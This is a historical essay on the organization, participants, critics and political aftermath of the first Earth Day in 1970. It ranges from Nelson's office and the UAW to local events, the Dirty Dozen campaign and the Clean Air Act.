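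### The "brick wall" on campus

Hayes began with the colleges. In the first week of January 1970 the office sent regional organizers to campuses around the country, and a week or two later they came back discouraged. Hayes recalled them saying it was like "running into a brick wall", because activist students did not care about the environment.

The staff then went through the letters that Nelson's speeches had brought in. Most were from women, most of them between 25 and 35, college-educated, and at home with young children in single-income families. They wanted to know what they could do. Hayes started sending his organizers to civic groups and community organizations instead. Rome found that similar women had campaigned against smoke and sewage throughout the 1960s.

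The trouble on campus gave the staff a strong reason to organize elsewhere, which they had in mind before the trouble began. According to Lewis, Nelson and Hayes had already agreed that the teach-ins should take place off campus wherever possible, and that they should seek help from unions and the League of Women Voters. Schools and churches had been writing to Nelson since the fall. It is therefore probably too simple to say that the students failed the cause and the mothers rescued it.

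Colleges also took part. By 2 March, when Hill's report appeared, the office estimated that more than 600 campuses were planning something. In April the number was about 1,500, according to Rome's essay for Process History, or 2,000, according to Nelson's *Earth Day '70* (1980). Students had been holding environmental events since at least December, according to The Ann Arbor Chronicle. It seems unlikely that they were generally indifferent in January if 600 campuses had signed up within two months.

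The most likely explanation is that the organizers, who had come up through the movements of the 1960s, looked first for student activists like themselves, and in early 1970 those students were busy with the war. Hill's report supports this, since it describes antiwar radicals complaining that the environment was drawing students' attention away from the Vietnam War and planning a counter-protest for mid-April. Early January was also a poor time to find anyone on a campus. Hayes's organizers may have met real resistance from student radicals and assumed that students in general felt the same way.

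### A new name and a mailing list

Nelson had called the event the National Teach-In on the Crisis of the Environment. His young staff thought "teach-in" sounded too academic and asked Julian Koenig, a well-known advertising man, for alternatives, and he included "Earth Day" among his suggestions. Rome says the staff first used the name on 18 January 1970, in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, and Nelson did not object.

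Hayes presents the new name as part of the turn away from the campuses. That leaves little time for the turn, since the organizers had set out less than three weeks before the advertisement appeared, although Lewis dates the advertisement to early February, which would leave more time. Either way, the new name suited the people who were writing in. A teach-in needs a hall and a qualified lecturer, but almost anyone could hold an Earth Day, including a church or garden club unfamiliar with teach-ins.

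The name "Earth Day" caught on slowly. The staff called their newsletter *Environmental Action: April 22*, and in March Hill was still writing about "E-Day". On April 22, a student newspaper in North Carolina published an article by Senator Nelson under the headline *Teach-In To Save The Earth* (Nelson 1970). He described a movement of young people and predicted that hundreds of thousands of Americans would take part. Evidently he had not updated his view of the event to reflect the mail he had received.

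Lewis calls the advertisement a masterstroke that immediately brought in contributions and interested the television networks. But donations ran thin in February, and Nelson considered shutting down the office. By then he believed local organizers would succeed without it.

The office reached those organizers mostly by post. It could not afford a toll-free telephone line until the last two months. Hayes explained in AARP's *Earth Day's First Organizer Denis Hayes Thinks 'Green' Is Winning* that the staff persuaded reporters to print the office's mailing address in their articles, and about a week later many letters would arrive. The staff added the senders to a mailing list that eventually had about 60,000 names. Volunteers ran envelopes through an addressing machine, stuffed them with newsletters and took them to the post office.

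Committees could read in the newsletter what other towns were planning and copy it. The office also sent out kits of suggestions for different ages. College students could hold seminars or shine spotlights on smokestacks at night, and high school students could do science projects, hand out bumper stickers or track down local polluters. The kits for community groups listed tours, possible lawsuits and an "Environmental Sunday" in the churches. A mother who had written to ask what she could do could now choose from these suggestions without having to join anything.

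### What the union contributed

The UAW had been campaigning on pollution for years and was one of the first organizations to promise Nelson money. A letter of 19 December 1969 from Walter Reuther, the union's president, records its pledge of $2,000. The AFL-CIO, the national labor federation, promised the same amount, while the Conservation Foundation promised $25,000 and Nelson himself $15,000.

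The union's larger contribution was in kind. When the office could no longer afford to handle the volume of mail, the UAW took over printing the newsletter and paid the postage. Hayes called the union the teach-in's biggest supporter "by far", and the UAW quotes him as saying that without it the first Earth Day "would have likely flopped". This is hard to reconcile with Nelson's belief in February that the event would succeed even if the office closed. Hayes was running the office and Nelson was reading the letters, so each may have exaggerated the importance of what he saw. It may be fairer to say that the UAW kept the national office running when the office could not easily pay for postage.

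The UAW's standing also helped the event, because the union's support made it difficult in 1970 to describe environmentalism as a hobby for the well-off. Reuther spoke at the Michigan teach-in on 13 March, and several unions took up the environment for the first time that spring. The UAW later broke with the environmentalists.

### The Michigan teach-in

The largest campus event, at the University of Michigan, took place six weeks before Earth Day because final exams there fell in late April. In the fall of 1969, at about the time Nelson was publicizing his idea, a few graduate students in the School of Natural Resources independently formed Environmental Action for Survival (ENACT), the group that organized the event. One of them, Doug Scott, was in Washington to lobby for wilderness when he walked into Nelson's office and announced what they were doing. He was the first student to do so,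 and he soon joined the board of Environmental Teach-In.

ENACT had far more resources than most campus groups. The university gave Scott and his co-chair, David Allan, fellowships so that they could work on the teach-in full time. In November the treasurer budgeted $43,100 for the event, according to the University of Michigan's history of the group. The entire national office had raised about that much by March. The university gave $5,000, and Ford, Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical also contributed.

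The corporate money angered antiwar radicals, who were already protesting against Dow for making napalm. George Coling of ENACT's planning committee replied that the group said "yes to the environment, no to the war", according to Bunk's *liberal activists have to think broadly and unite across lines*. The organizers kept the donations and went on criticizing the donors. Most of the group's leaders were men. Early on, the steering committee had 14 men and one woman, Sue Harding.

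The teach-in opened on 11 March in the university's basketball arena. About 14,000 people paid 50 cents each to get in, and thousands more listened to loudspeakers in the parking lot. The Chicago cast of the musical *Hair* sang, and Nelson said in his speech that a decent environment was one without ghettos, hunger or war. Over the next few days there were about 125 events, including school assemblies, science symposiums and a mass walk along the Huron River. The University of Michigan's *Teach-In for the Environment* gives an estimate of 50,000 participants, which presumably counts many people more than once, but the opening night alone was four times the size of the 1965 teach-in.

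Other campuses used Michigan as a model. In February ENACT had invited students from about 50 colleges to a planning workshop, as Zani recounts in *This is the dawning*, and Nelson sent a telegram saying that he looked to the group to provide a pattern for the rest. The University of Michigan's *A World of Good* credits the teach-in with inspiring events at 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools. That can't be right, since more than 600 campuses had planned events before Michigan's began. The teach-in did show reporters and other students that an environmental event could fill an arena, on a campus whose activists had invented the antiwar teach-in.

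### How far the colleges carried the event

If Rome's figures are roughly right, perhaps one in eight of the places that held events were colleges, and most of the rest were elementary and high schools. The National Education Association, the teachers' organization, estimated that 10 million pupils took part, which would be half of the 20 million participants usually reported for the day.

The Washington office had little to do with this. Rozanne Weissman, of the association's public relations department, heard about Nelson's plan in October 1969 and sent a memo to the editors of its state journals. She later interviewed Nelson and sent them the interview too, so his proposal reached hundreds of thousands of teachers by mail, along with lesson ideas. Pennsylvania's teachers received ten tips for planning a teach-in and advice to tell their classes about the deaths at Donora.

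One employee with access to a mailing list may therefore have reached more people than all of Hayes's campus organizers. But the pupils are weaker evidence of public concern than the crowd in Ann Arbor, because children whose teachers held environmental lessons had not chosen to attend, and neither had the children in the Junior Audubon classes.

Students mattered more as organizers than as attendees. Rome estimates in the University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* (2020) that teenagers and people in their twenties organized most of the events. Campuses also got most of the press coverage. But an event confined to colleges, as Nelson first imagined it, would have been much smaller and would have missed the people who were writing to him.

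### Nobody in charge

In the fall of 1969 Nelson asked Fred Dutton, an experienced Democratic campaign manager, for advice, and Dutton drew up a plan that resembled a presidential campaign. Staff in Washington would choose organizers at 40 institutions, vet the student volunteers and supply a standard curriculum with position papers. The plan also called for a publicity team and an official song, poster and button. Nelson took the advice on fundraising and office management but turned down the rest, and he told people to observe the day "in any way they want".

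In *The Genius of Earth Day*, Rome treats this refusal, together with the choice of a teach-in, as Nelson's real achievement. Because Washington gave no instructions, local organizers had to decide for themselves what counted as an environmental problem in their town, whether to invite speakers from industry, and whose money to accept. Most worked in groups formed only for the occasion. High school students chose names such as YUK, for Youth Uncovering Crud, while adults usually called themselves an Earth Day committee. Housewives ran many of the community events, often with young doctors, lawyers and planners, and sometimes with clergy or union members.

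Local control also widened the range of issues without anyone in Washington having to argue for it. Birmingham, Alabama, which had some of the dirtiest air in the country, held a "Right to Live Week", and Cleveland held a "Crisis in the Environment Week". Under Dutton's plan, somebody would have had to decide how much of the curriculum should cover air pollution and how much should cover wilderness, and a committee of conservationists and union officials could have spent a long time on that decision.

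Nelson left the events to local organizers partly out of necessity. He said later that he had neither the time nor the resources to organize 20 million people, and a staff of 20 could not have supervised thousands of events. But it was also a choice, because he had turned down Dutton's plan for 40 campuses, which the office might have managed. The staff also decided against a march on Washington or any other main event, as Lemann notes, so reporters had to look for the story in their own cities.

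The drawback was a mixed message. Nelson wanted a respectable show of concern that politicians of both parties could join. Hayes told Hill that people must stop looking for salvation in economic growth, and warned of the death of the human species. The kits offered bumper stickers. A law student quoted in The Daily Reporter (1970) thought it was "beautiful" that pollution brought radicals together with members of the John Birch Society, a far-right anticommunist group. People with such different politics can agree that dirty air is bad, but probably not on what a government should do about it.

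Rome accepts that most participants went home without an agreed program. Some were ready to lobby for new laws, while others wanted to put pressure on companies or rethink how they lived. He argues that the lack of a program did little harm, since environmental problems have many causes and no single law could have dealt with them all. His argument seems right for Nelson's immediate purpose of showing Congress how many people cared. But the same lack would have been a serious weakness in a campaign with a single demand, like the one against fallout.

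As evidence for local control, Rome compares 1970 with the twentieth anniversary in 1990, when Hayes and a professional staff ran the event nationally with $3 million, focus groups and a slogan. The 1990 event drew bigger crowds in many cities, including more than a million people in New York's Central Park, yet Hayes himself concedes that the 1970 event had more impact. The comparison is only suggestive, because by 1990 the idea was no longer new and the country already had its main pollution laws. Central control can also draw large crowds, so if Rome is right, the benefit of leaving local organizers alone was what they learned from doing the work themselves.

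### The small part of the conservation clubs

The established conservation groups did not lead the teach-in. Rome found that a well-established organization took charge in only a few places. Lemann writes that there were no big environmental groups to support the event, which is true in that the Sierra Club and Audubon were still mainly concerned with land and wildlife. They found a new audience for their existing causes on Earth Day.

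Conservationists did help in other ways. The Conservation Foundation made the largest early pledge, and its president, Sydney Howe, sat on the steering committee. Friends of the Earth, a new group, published a paperback for the teach-in, *The Environmental Handbook*, and sold out the first edition. Many individual club members probably joined their local committees too.

Nelson was able to organize the teach-in without changing the clubs' minds about what conservation meant. Some of the Sierra Club's older members would have resisted a national campaign about sewage and smog. He bypassed them and turned to reporters, teachers, a union and the people who wrote him letters, and the teach-in took place seven months after his speech in Seattle.

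## 22 April 1970: who took part and who objected

Congress shut down on 22 April 1970 so that its members could give speeches. About two-thirds of them did so, from both parties, Rome says in an interview with Curwood (2026), *The History of Earth Day*. Senator Thomas McIntyre gave fourteen speeches in his home state of New Hampshire, according to EBSCO's entry on Earth Day. Olney's radio program, also called *The History of Earth Day*, puts the total at more than 35,000 speakers and 12,000 events.

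### How firm is the 20 million?

About 10,000 schools and between 1,500 and 2,000 colleges held events. Writers more often repeat another number, 20 million participants, which is much less secure. United Press International's *Earth Day activities attract many*, which a Kansas student newspaper printed the next day, reported only "hundreds of thousands". (It also reported that Earth, Texas, had done nothing special. "It just slipped up on us," said the president of the chamber of commerce.)

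Irish America traces the figure of 20 million participants to a wire-service tally. If so, the wire services must have made it after the first stories went out, or counted something different. Hayes, who had good reason to favor the number, called it an "estimate that has now become the revealed wisdom" in a Harvard Gazette interview republished by The Daily Climate. Nelson spoke of "20 million demonstrators", as quoted in EARTH Magazine's *The first Earth Day*, although most of those people can't have been demonstrating. Guinness World Records now lists 20 million, and *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) gives 20 to 25 million. Rome was more careful in a 2010 article in *Environmental History*, where he wrote of "millions" and acknowledged that we know remarkably little about the events.

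The National Education Association's estimate of 10 million pupils accounts for half of the 20 million total. EBSCO also reports ceremonies in about 2,000 communities. If each of those communities and each of 2,000 colleges drew 1,000 people, that would add four million, and the big-city rallies would add a few hundred thousand more. This rough sum is still under 15 million. Reaching 20 million would take larger crowds almost everywhere, or more pupils than the association estimated.

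The association's number is also uncertain. Ten million pupils in 10,000 schools would average 1,000 per school, so either whole large schools took part or many schools went uncounted. Uncounted schools are quite likely, because about four in five high school and college students in a survey from the time, cited by Hungerman and Moorthy, said their school had held an event. It is probably safest to conclude that more than ten million people took part, most of them in classrooms, and that the "hundreds of thousands" in the first wire story were the people reporters could see in the streets.

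### Why so many were schoolchildren

Pupils were already in class that Wednesday, so a teacher could hold an event without finding a hall, a speaker or an audience. Clean air was also an easier subject for a principal to approve than the war in Vietnam. Some schools closed for the day so that pupils and teachers could pick up litter.

Taking part could be as simple as writing a letter. In and around Cleveland, children wrote in class to the mayor, Carl Stokes, who received hundreds of letters. *Where the River Burned*, a history of the city's environmental troubles, describes a second-grade class in which every child sent the same few sentences asking for clean air. The exercise was partly handwriting practice, but the school was four blocks from a large coal-burning power plant, so these children had more reason to write than most.

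Older pupils often did more. High school students in Omaha bought up the city's gas masks and wore them for the day. In Ripon, Wisconsin, merchants offered schoolchildren a cent for every discarded can and expected to pay about $100. Some 350 children brought in enough cans that the merchants owed $250.54. Because the merchants paid by the can, Ripon's count of roughly 25,000 may be the most reliable figure from the day.

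### New York's closed avenue

Mayor John Lindsay closed Fifth Avenue to cars for two hours, from 14th Street to 59th, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com. At dawn, about 300 volunteers aged 8 to 80 had cleaned Union Square, at the southern end of the route. An estimated 250,000 people came to the square that day to hear speeches, watch a stage show and stroll along 14th Street, which was also free of traffic. The University at Buffalo (2020), drawing on Rome's research, describes picnics and bottles of Hudson River water on the avenue.

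The crowd formed partly because anyone who worked or shopped in midtown could join it by stepping outside, which made it hard to tell committed participants from curious onlookers. Michael Grosso of the Fifth Avenue Association went along with the closure but told United Press International that "all this circus type activity will accomplish nothing".

The cars came back after two hours, but the crowd made a more lasting impression on the news media. Hayes climbed a speakers' platform several stories high and could not see the end of the crowd. He points out that the television networks, the wire services, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the *New York Times* all had their headquarters in New York. Their editors could see an enormous crowd from the window while reports arrived from thousands of smaller places. This probably helps explain why the press, and later everyone else, found a total in the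 tens of millions easy to believe. In Albany on the same day, Governor Nelson Rockefeller signed a law creating a state Department of Environmental Conservation and dedicated a bicycle rack.

### Albion's river bank

Walt Pomeroy, a geology student at Albion College, organized Earth Day in Albion, Michigan, a small college town on the Kalamazoo River. The participants were mainly residents and students. According to Hungerman and Moorthy, Pomeroy led a group that cleaned up a stretch of the river bank, and students then gathered at the college to smash cans. They sold the aluminum cans for scrap and sent the others back to the manufacturers to suggest they switch to a reusable material. Pupils from nearby schools picked up litter.

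The city had asked the students to clear that stretch of river for a park, which is still open. Albion also set up a recycling center after Earth Day, before curbside collection existed. Relative to the town's size, the day produced more tangible results in Albion than in New York.

Hungerman and Moorthy warn against giving Earth Day all the credit. Many towns were taking similar steps in the early 1970s, and Albion's students may have turned out because they knew the city government was already willing to listen. The city had a plan for the park before the students cleared anything, which supports this warning. Earth Day provided a large amount of free labor on a fixed date, which may have been what the plan needed.

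### Philadelphia's committee and its sponsors

In Philadelphia the idea came from four city planning students at the University of Pennsylvania. Austan Librach became chairman of their committee, which soon decided that it needed a full-time director. It hired Edward Furia, a 28-year-old with new degrees in law and planning, on condition that he raise the money for his own salary. "I was not an environmentalist," he recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *1970* (1990). He wanted to sell a set of values much as Procter & Gamble sold soap, and he brought in an advertising man, Elliot Curson. (Ira Einhorn, a local activist, later claimed to have led the event, but the organizers deny it in WHYY's *How ‘Filthydelphia’ made Earth Day a thing*.)

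Furia went first to the Philadelphia Gas Works, which gave him $10,000. The company was promoting natural gas as a clean alternative to coal and oil, so it stood to gain from a campaign against dirty air. More than sixty companies then contributed goods and services. Xerox lent a copying machine, Bell provided telephones and Scott Paper supplied the paper for the program.

The largest gift came from businessmen who had been planning to attack the committee. In *Exquisite Irony*, Furia recalls an anonymous caller who told him that the Chamber of Commerce was raising $50,000 for a newspaper supplement defending business's environmental record. He and Librach put on suits, carried briefcases and knocked at the door of the bank boardroom where a Chamber committee was meeting. They told about thirty businessmen that the supplement would backfire and proposed giving the money to Earth Week instead.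 The Chamber's president, Thacher Longstreth, had read *Silent Spring* and supported them. He later brought them $30,000 without conditions.

CBS News reported at the time that business had provided 30 percent of a $30,000 budget, or about $9,000. Furia's figures add up to $40,000 from two donors alone. He was recalling them decades later, and CBS may have had an early budget, so the exact share is uncertain. Either way, the committee could not have done nearly as much without business support.

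The money paid for a whole week of events. In early April a truck had dropped eleven burlap bags on Chestnut Street, and the people inside rolled about and groaned "I'm dying" at lunchtime pedestrians. Lectures covered much more than air pollution. At Villanova University the biologist Paul Ehrlich told about 1,200 people that population growth was the main cause of environmental damage. Patricia McBroom, the *Inquirer*'s science writer, had already objected in her column that a high standard of living caused the pollution and that blaming population drew attention away from waste.

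On Earth Day, a crowd gathered in Philadelphia's Fairmount Park to hear Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the poet Allen Ginsberg and others. The *Inquirer* counted 25,000 to 30,000 people, while PBS gives more than 20,000 and the Philadelphia encyclopedia entry *Environmental Movement* gives 40,000 to 60,000. A national total can hardly be exact when estimates for one crowd differ by a factor of two or three. Distillations' *Philadelphia Earth Week, Fifty Years On* (2020) recounts that a CBS reporter saw a few older people, a few Black people and some of the poor in the park, but "mainly white, middle-class young people".

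The committee's most useful result came two weeks before the rally, when the city gave in to two months of pressure and released data on industrial polluters that it had long kept secret. As planners, Furia and Librach had wanted to know exactly which pollutants were going into which rivers, and they had assumed that the city's health department knew, Furia explains in *Exposing Dirty Secrets in 1970 at Philadelphia’s Public Health Department*. Local industry also sent technicians to two symposiums, whose thick volumes of proceedings served for years as manuals on what to do.

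### Black leaders' objections

Philadelphia's organizers wanted everyone in the city to feel welcome, but prominent Black leaders there, including the community organizer Herman Wrice, met to discuss poverty, racism, slum housing and unemployment, which they thought people should be rallying about. Many in the city suspected that white people were using ecology as an excuse to abandon the struggle for racial equality.

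Richard Hatcher, the Black mayor of Gary, Indiana, made the most quoted version of this complaint. He said that concern with the environment had managed to "distract the nation from the human problems of black and brown Americans", something George Wallace, the segregationist politician from Alabama, could not do. Time's *The Rise of Anti-Ecology*, a 1970 article on the backlash, printed the remark and called Black Americans in general the most vocal opponents. Hatcher knew what pollution was like, since Gary was a steel town, and Hayes compares its air at the time to New Delhi's today.

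Carl Stokes, the first Black mayor of a large American city, took a similar view in Cleveland. He proclaimed "Crisis in the Environment Week" but declined to take part. According to Signal Cleveland, he told activists the week before that he feared the attention to pollution was coming at the expense of poverty. In 1969 Cleveland had passed a new air pollution ordinance, and his administration had tried to make a Lake Erie beach safe for swimming. But the city's money was limited, and he thought housing, food and clothing for the poor should come before clean air and water.

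The children's letters to Stokes give his complaint some support. Most came from the suburbs, and many asked him to clean up the city's smoke, but they contained little about its poverty, poor housing or racial inequality. *Where the River Burned* suggests that such subjects probably seemed out of place in an Earth Day letter.

Organizers replied that the problems had common causes. Philadelphia's Earth Week Committee listed poverty and racism alongside dirty air and water in its statement *Earth Week 1970 Why* (1970). The statement was sincere enough, but Black and Mexican American organizers in other cities replied more convincingly by taking up problems in their own neighborhoods.

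In St. Louis, the Metropolitan Committee for Black Survival staged a play on Earth Day called "Black Survival". Its scenes showed how lead paint and air pollution harmed Black families' health, according to *Our Commitment to Black Survival and Environmental Justice*. Lead paint mainly endangered people who had to live in old, decaying houses, whereas the fallout that the city's tooth survey had tracked reached every family that drank milk. *Get the Lead Out* (2010), in the *Journal of Urban History*, describes how residents of the city's poorest Black neighborhoods campaigned in the early 1970s to make officials deal with their children's lead poisoning. It links the bad housing to discrimination and to the city's loss of jobs and residents.

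In Albuquerque, Arturo Sandoval and a Mexican American student group at the University of New Mexico organized a march to South Barelas, a Mexican American neighborhood with a waste treatment plant that smelled and left a film of dust on everything. Sandoval was a leader in the Chicano civil rights movement who also worked for Hayes's national office, and he wanted people of color to appear in the national coverage. *Earth Day is turning 50* (University at Buffalo, 2020) reports that about 300 people took part, with a mariachi band and a rider on horseback. Sandoval told Mangan (2020), in *Earth Day, White Privilege and Decolonizing the Mind*, that the march got the city to move the plant much further south.

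These events weaken Hatcher's argument that concern for the environment had to draw attention away from race, because in South Barelas and in the St. Louis slums the two were the same problem. But he had a point about Earth Day as most people observed it, since the crowds on Fifth Avenue had not come out over lead paint or a neighborhood waste plant. Sandoval felt out of place among his mostly middle-class colleagues. He says that Chicano and Black activists generally stayed away because they were fighting for survival on local issues and had no time for Earth Day. If he is right, many of them might have joined a campaign that began with those issues, but a better speech about the unity of all causes would have made little difference.

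### The New Left and the sponsors

Some student radicals also called the environment a distraction, but from the Vietnam War rather than from poverty. On Earth Day, an article in The Harvard Crimson argued that the Nixon administration had taken up the issue hoping to draw young people away from antiwar radicals and Black militants and back to harmless politics. The article had some evidence, since an assistant secretary of the Interior was touring the country putting on government-sponsored teach-ins. EBSCO records that 1,500 employees of the department visited campuses. *Time* reported that some chapters of Students for a Democratic Society opposed the ecology movement simply because Nixon supported it.

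Nixon made little use of the day itself. United Press International remarked that he seemed to be the only public figure in the country not making a speech. Some participants challenged the government. About 2,500 people demonstrated outside the Interior Department against oil leases, and police arrested thirteen people for blocking traffic at Boston's airport in a protest against its expansion. In Philadelphia, the cast of *Hair* and the Native American rock band Redbone performed antiwar songs at the Earth Week rallies.

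Events over the next two weeks are better evidence against the radicals' fear. Nixon sent troops into Cambodia, and National Guardsmen shot four students dead at Kent State University in Ohio. Hayes recalls that the environment "completely disappeared from the radar". Spending a day on pollution evidently hadn't stopped students from protesting against the war.

The complaint about corporate sponsors is harder to dismiss. Many companies used the day to make announcements. Scott Paper publicized a $36 million pollution-control project, and Sun Oil and Texas Gulf Sulphur promised research. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, which critics called a major polluter, sent representatives to teach-ins and rallies. One company's Earth Day advertisement showed a young couple on a beach and saluted "millions of earnest young people". A later article in Time suggests that such companies were benefiting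 from those young people's work without contributing to it, though it adds that the companies' eagerness showed that environmentalism had become respectable.

In Philadelphia, some of the committee's radical members had argued that going to the Chamber of Commerce meant going to the enemy. Furia answered that they needed the money and that he had told the businessmen the committee would keep publicizing pollution. The release of the city's data supports him. Speakers were also free to criticize industry. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who spoke at a rally on the eve of Earth Day, called Muskie's clean-air laws "cosmetic" and too easy on polluters.

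Even so, the need to keep everyone involved may have affected the message. Furia wanted "a convocation not a confrontation" that would include polluters of every kind, from ordinary citizens to industry. Curson, who ran the advertising, said the campaign identified problems in a positive way but gave no specific instructions for solving them. Businesses did not buy silence in Philadelphia, but they helped pay for this rather gentle advertising. A company could sponsor such a campaign with little risk of funding a demand that it shut down a furnace.

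### Lenin's birthday and other objections from the right

The first Earth Day fell on the hundredth anniversary of Vladimir Lenin's birth, as newspapers from Alabama to Alaska pointed out. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society, called the movement "one of the subversive element's last steps". James Bentley, Georgia's comptroller general, spent $1,600 of public money on telegrams warning of a possible left-wing plot, and later had to apologize and pay for them himself. Northland College notes that the John Birch Society also raised the coincidence and that some conservative officials refused to approve events.

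The claim that communists were behind the event was easy to answer, since Nelson's office had chosen the date because it suited the college calendar. The radical left's hostility to the event also made the claim hard to believe. Events in some towns do seem to have lost official support because of it, but it cannot have persuaded many politicians, since two-thirds of Congress were out making speeches.

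Other conservatives made arguments that deserved a better answer. The columnist William F. Buckley considered the environment a diversion from more important national priorities, as did the far-left Progressive Labor Party. The economist Milton Friedman predicted that the movement would be a passing fad, and objected to people who treated corporations as "evil devils". He argued that consumers were the real source of most pollution, because companies pollute while making things people want to buy. Many local organizers would have partly agreed. Furia counted ordinary citizens among the polluters, and students all over the country were attacking the private car. But a driver in 1970 could not get clean air by shopping carefully, because other people breathed most of the exhaust from any one car. Friedman's argument therefore does not show that regulation is unnecessary.

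Some employers warned that pollution controls would lead to job losses. U.S. Steel threatened to close its plants in Duluth, Minnesota, rather than spend $8 million on controls that the state required, and city officials feared the loss of 2,500 jobs. Armco Steel had already shut eight furnaces in Houston for a similar reason, though they were old and might have closed soon anyway. Companies have an obvious interest in making such threats, but a steelworker in Duluth had little way of knowing whether U.S. Steel was bluffing, and the Earth Day speeches about clean air did not promise him another job.

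### Who joined and who stayed away

Earth Day widened participation more than anything else the movement had done. Most of the new participants were children, teenagers and their teachers, but many were adults who had never worked on the environment before. Rome says tens of thousands of people spoke about it in public for the first time. Politicians of both parties took part, as did companies that might have paid for advertisements against the cause a few months earlier.

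The day did much less to bring in the poor, Black and Mexican American communities, or the antiwar left. EBSCO calls it a predominantly white, middle-class affair, which matches what the CBS reporter saw in Fairmount Park. EBSCO also cites polls from 1969 in which only 33 percent of Black Americans wanted the government to pay more attention to environmental issues. Questions about "the environment" may well have missed people who worried about lead paint or the smell of a waste plant but thought of these as housing or neighborhood problems. In St. Louis and Albuquerque, organizers who already belonged to the affected communities connected such problems to the environment.

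## From one day to laws, elections and organizations, 1970 to 1972

On 22 April 1970 Michael McCloskey, who ran the Sierra Club's staff, spoke to 3,000 people at the University of Minnesota. In mid-May he gave the last of his Earth Day speeches at Tulane University in New Orleans, and few people came. "Suddenly, it was all over," he wrote in *Taking Over As Environmentalism Takes Off* (2005). After the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State, the campuses had gone back to protesting against the Vietnam War.

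Within eight months of Earth Day, the country had a new federal agency and a strong clean-air law, and the event's organizers had helped defeat several members of Congress. The dates support only part of Denis Hayes's account, in which the crowds led to an election victory and the election frightened Congress into passing laws.

### The Dirty Dozen

On the eve of Earth Day, the staff of the Washington office set up a lobbying group called Environmental Action. Later that year it published a list of 12 members of the House of Representatives it wanted voters to remove, and called them the "Dirty Dozen".

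Hayes explained how the group chose them in a Harvard Gazette interview that The Daily Climate republished. Each had a bad record on the environment, had won the previous election by a fairly narrow margin, and came from a district with an important environmental problem and a strong Earth Day organization. All but the first of these conditions concerned whether the member could lose, so the group would not target a worse offender in a safe seat. Choosing districts with strong organizations also gave the local committees from April a campaign to work on in the fall.

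The campaign cost about $50,000, or a little over $4,000 per target. According to HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017), hundreds of students went to the districts to turn out voters, though many were too young to vote. Paul McCloskey, the Republican congressman who co-chaired Earth Day, remembers in KQED's *Co-sponsor of First Earth Day Hopes to Repeat Its Political Impact* that everyone laughed at the list as the work of "a bunch of kids".

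Seven of the 12 lost: both Democrats on the list and five of the ten Republicans. The first defeat came in a September primary, though veterans of the campaign often describe all seven as November defeats. George Fallon of Baltimore, a powerful opponent of mass transit, chaired the House Public Works Committee, which controlled popular construction projects. He lost the Democratic nomination to a young challenger, Paul Sarbanes. "If Fallon was vulnerable, everyone in politics was vulnerable," Hayes wrote in a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again* (2019).

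A primary defeat is somewhat better evidence that the campaign worked than a general-election defeat. The president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm election, so some of the five Republicans might have lost anyway. Fallon lost to another Democrat, which a national swing between the parties can't explain, although his voters may have had other reasons to want a change.

Hayes says that people voting mainly on the environment outnumbered the margin of victory in these races. He cites no polls, and his claim is hard to verify without them. Seven defeats out of 12 is still striking, because sitting members of Congress usually win. But the organizers had picked members who were likely to lose, so we can't credit the campaign with all seven.

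Environmentalists also planned to campaign against politicians before Earth Day. *Organizing For 1970*, a 1969 article in American Heritage, reports that Friends of the Earth planned to support and oppose candidates in the next year's congressional races. Earth Day supplied the local groups that could do this campaigning.

### What came before what

The main events happened in this order.

| Date | Event |
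|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act |
| February 1970 | Nixon sends Congress a special message on the environment; the House rejects a bill to increase logging in national forests |
| 22 April 1970 | Earth Day |
| 10 June 1970 | The House passes its clean air bill with one vote against |
| 9 July 1970 | Nixon sends Congress his plan for an Environmental Protection Agency |
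| September 1970 | Fallon loses his primary; on 22 September the Senate passes its clean air bill 73–0 |
| 3 November 1970 | General election |
| 2 December 1970 | The Environmental Protection Agency opens |
| 31 December 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for a supersonic airliner |
| June 1972 | The Environmental Protection Agency bans most uses of DDT |
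| October 1972 | Congress passes the Clean Water Act over Nixon's veto |

Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act sixteen weeks before Earth Day, so Earth Day did not cause it. Congress had been working on the subject since at least 1968, when it produced a white paper on a national environmental policy. By September 1969 it had so much environmental business that its research service set up a new division to track it, according to the Library of Congress' *Environmental Affairs in the 91st Congress, 1st Session* (1970).

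The act requires federal agencies to document the environmental effects of what they propose and tell the public what they find. Michael McCloskey, who gave the lead testimony for the groups that supported it, admits that he did not foresee how important this requirement would be. On Earth Day, Secretary of the Interior Walter Hickel announced that he would issue a permit for an 800-mile oil pipeline across Alaska once "all the requirements of law have been met". The Wilderness Society sued, pointing out that nobody had written the required statement for the pipeline, and a judge blocked the pipeline under the act, which Congress had passed before Earth Day.

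Congress responded to letters before Earth Day too. Eight groups, led by a Sierra Club organizer, fought the National Timber Supply Bill, which would have increased logging in the national forests. Constituents sent Congress 150,000 letters and telegrams within a few weeks, about fifteen times as many as it had received over the Echo Park dam by the start of 1955. On 23 February 1970 the House rejected the bill, 228 to 150.

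Hayes credits the Dirty Dozen more directly with the Clean Air Act than with any other law. He points to the unanimous Senate vote and the single vote against in the House, and says that Congress was "running scared". But both chambers had passed their bills before the November election, and the House voted three months before Fallon lost. Senators had even less reason to worry about the list, because it named only House members.

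The election may still have affected the final bill. The Senate bill was stronger than the House bill, and negotiators from the two chambers did not settle on a final text until December, when they mostly kept the Senate's version. By then the House negotiators knew what had happened to Fallon and the others, which may have made them less willing to fight for the weaker bill. Earth Day came before all of these votes, so it is a more likely cause of the near-unanimity than the election.

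No major environmental bill passed both houses of Congress in 1971, Time reported in early 1972, although Nixon had proposed a 14-point program and members had introduced many bills of their own. This also suggests that the election had not frightened Congress. The economy was weak, and lawmakers had begun to ask who would pay. In November 1971 the House voted 221 to 152 against a proposal to make manufacturers prove that their pesticides were safe, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971).

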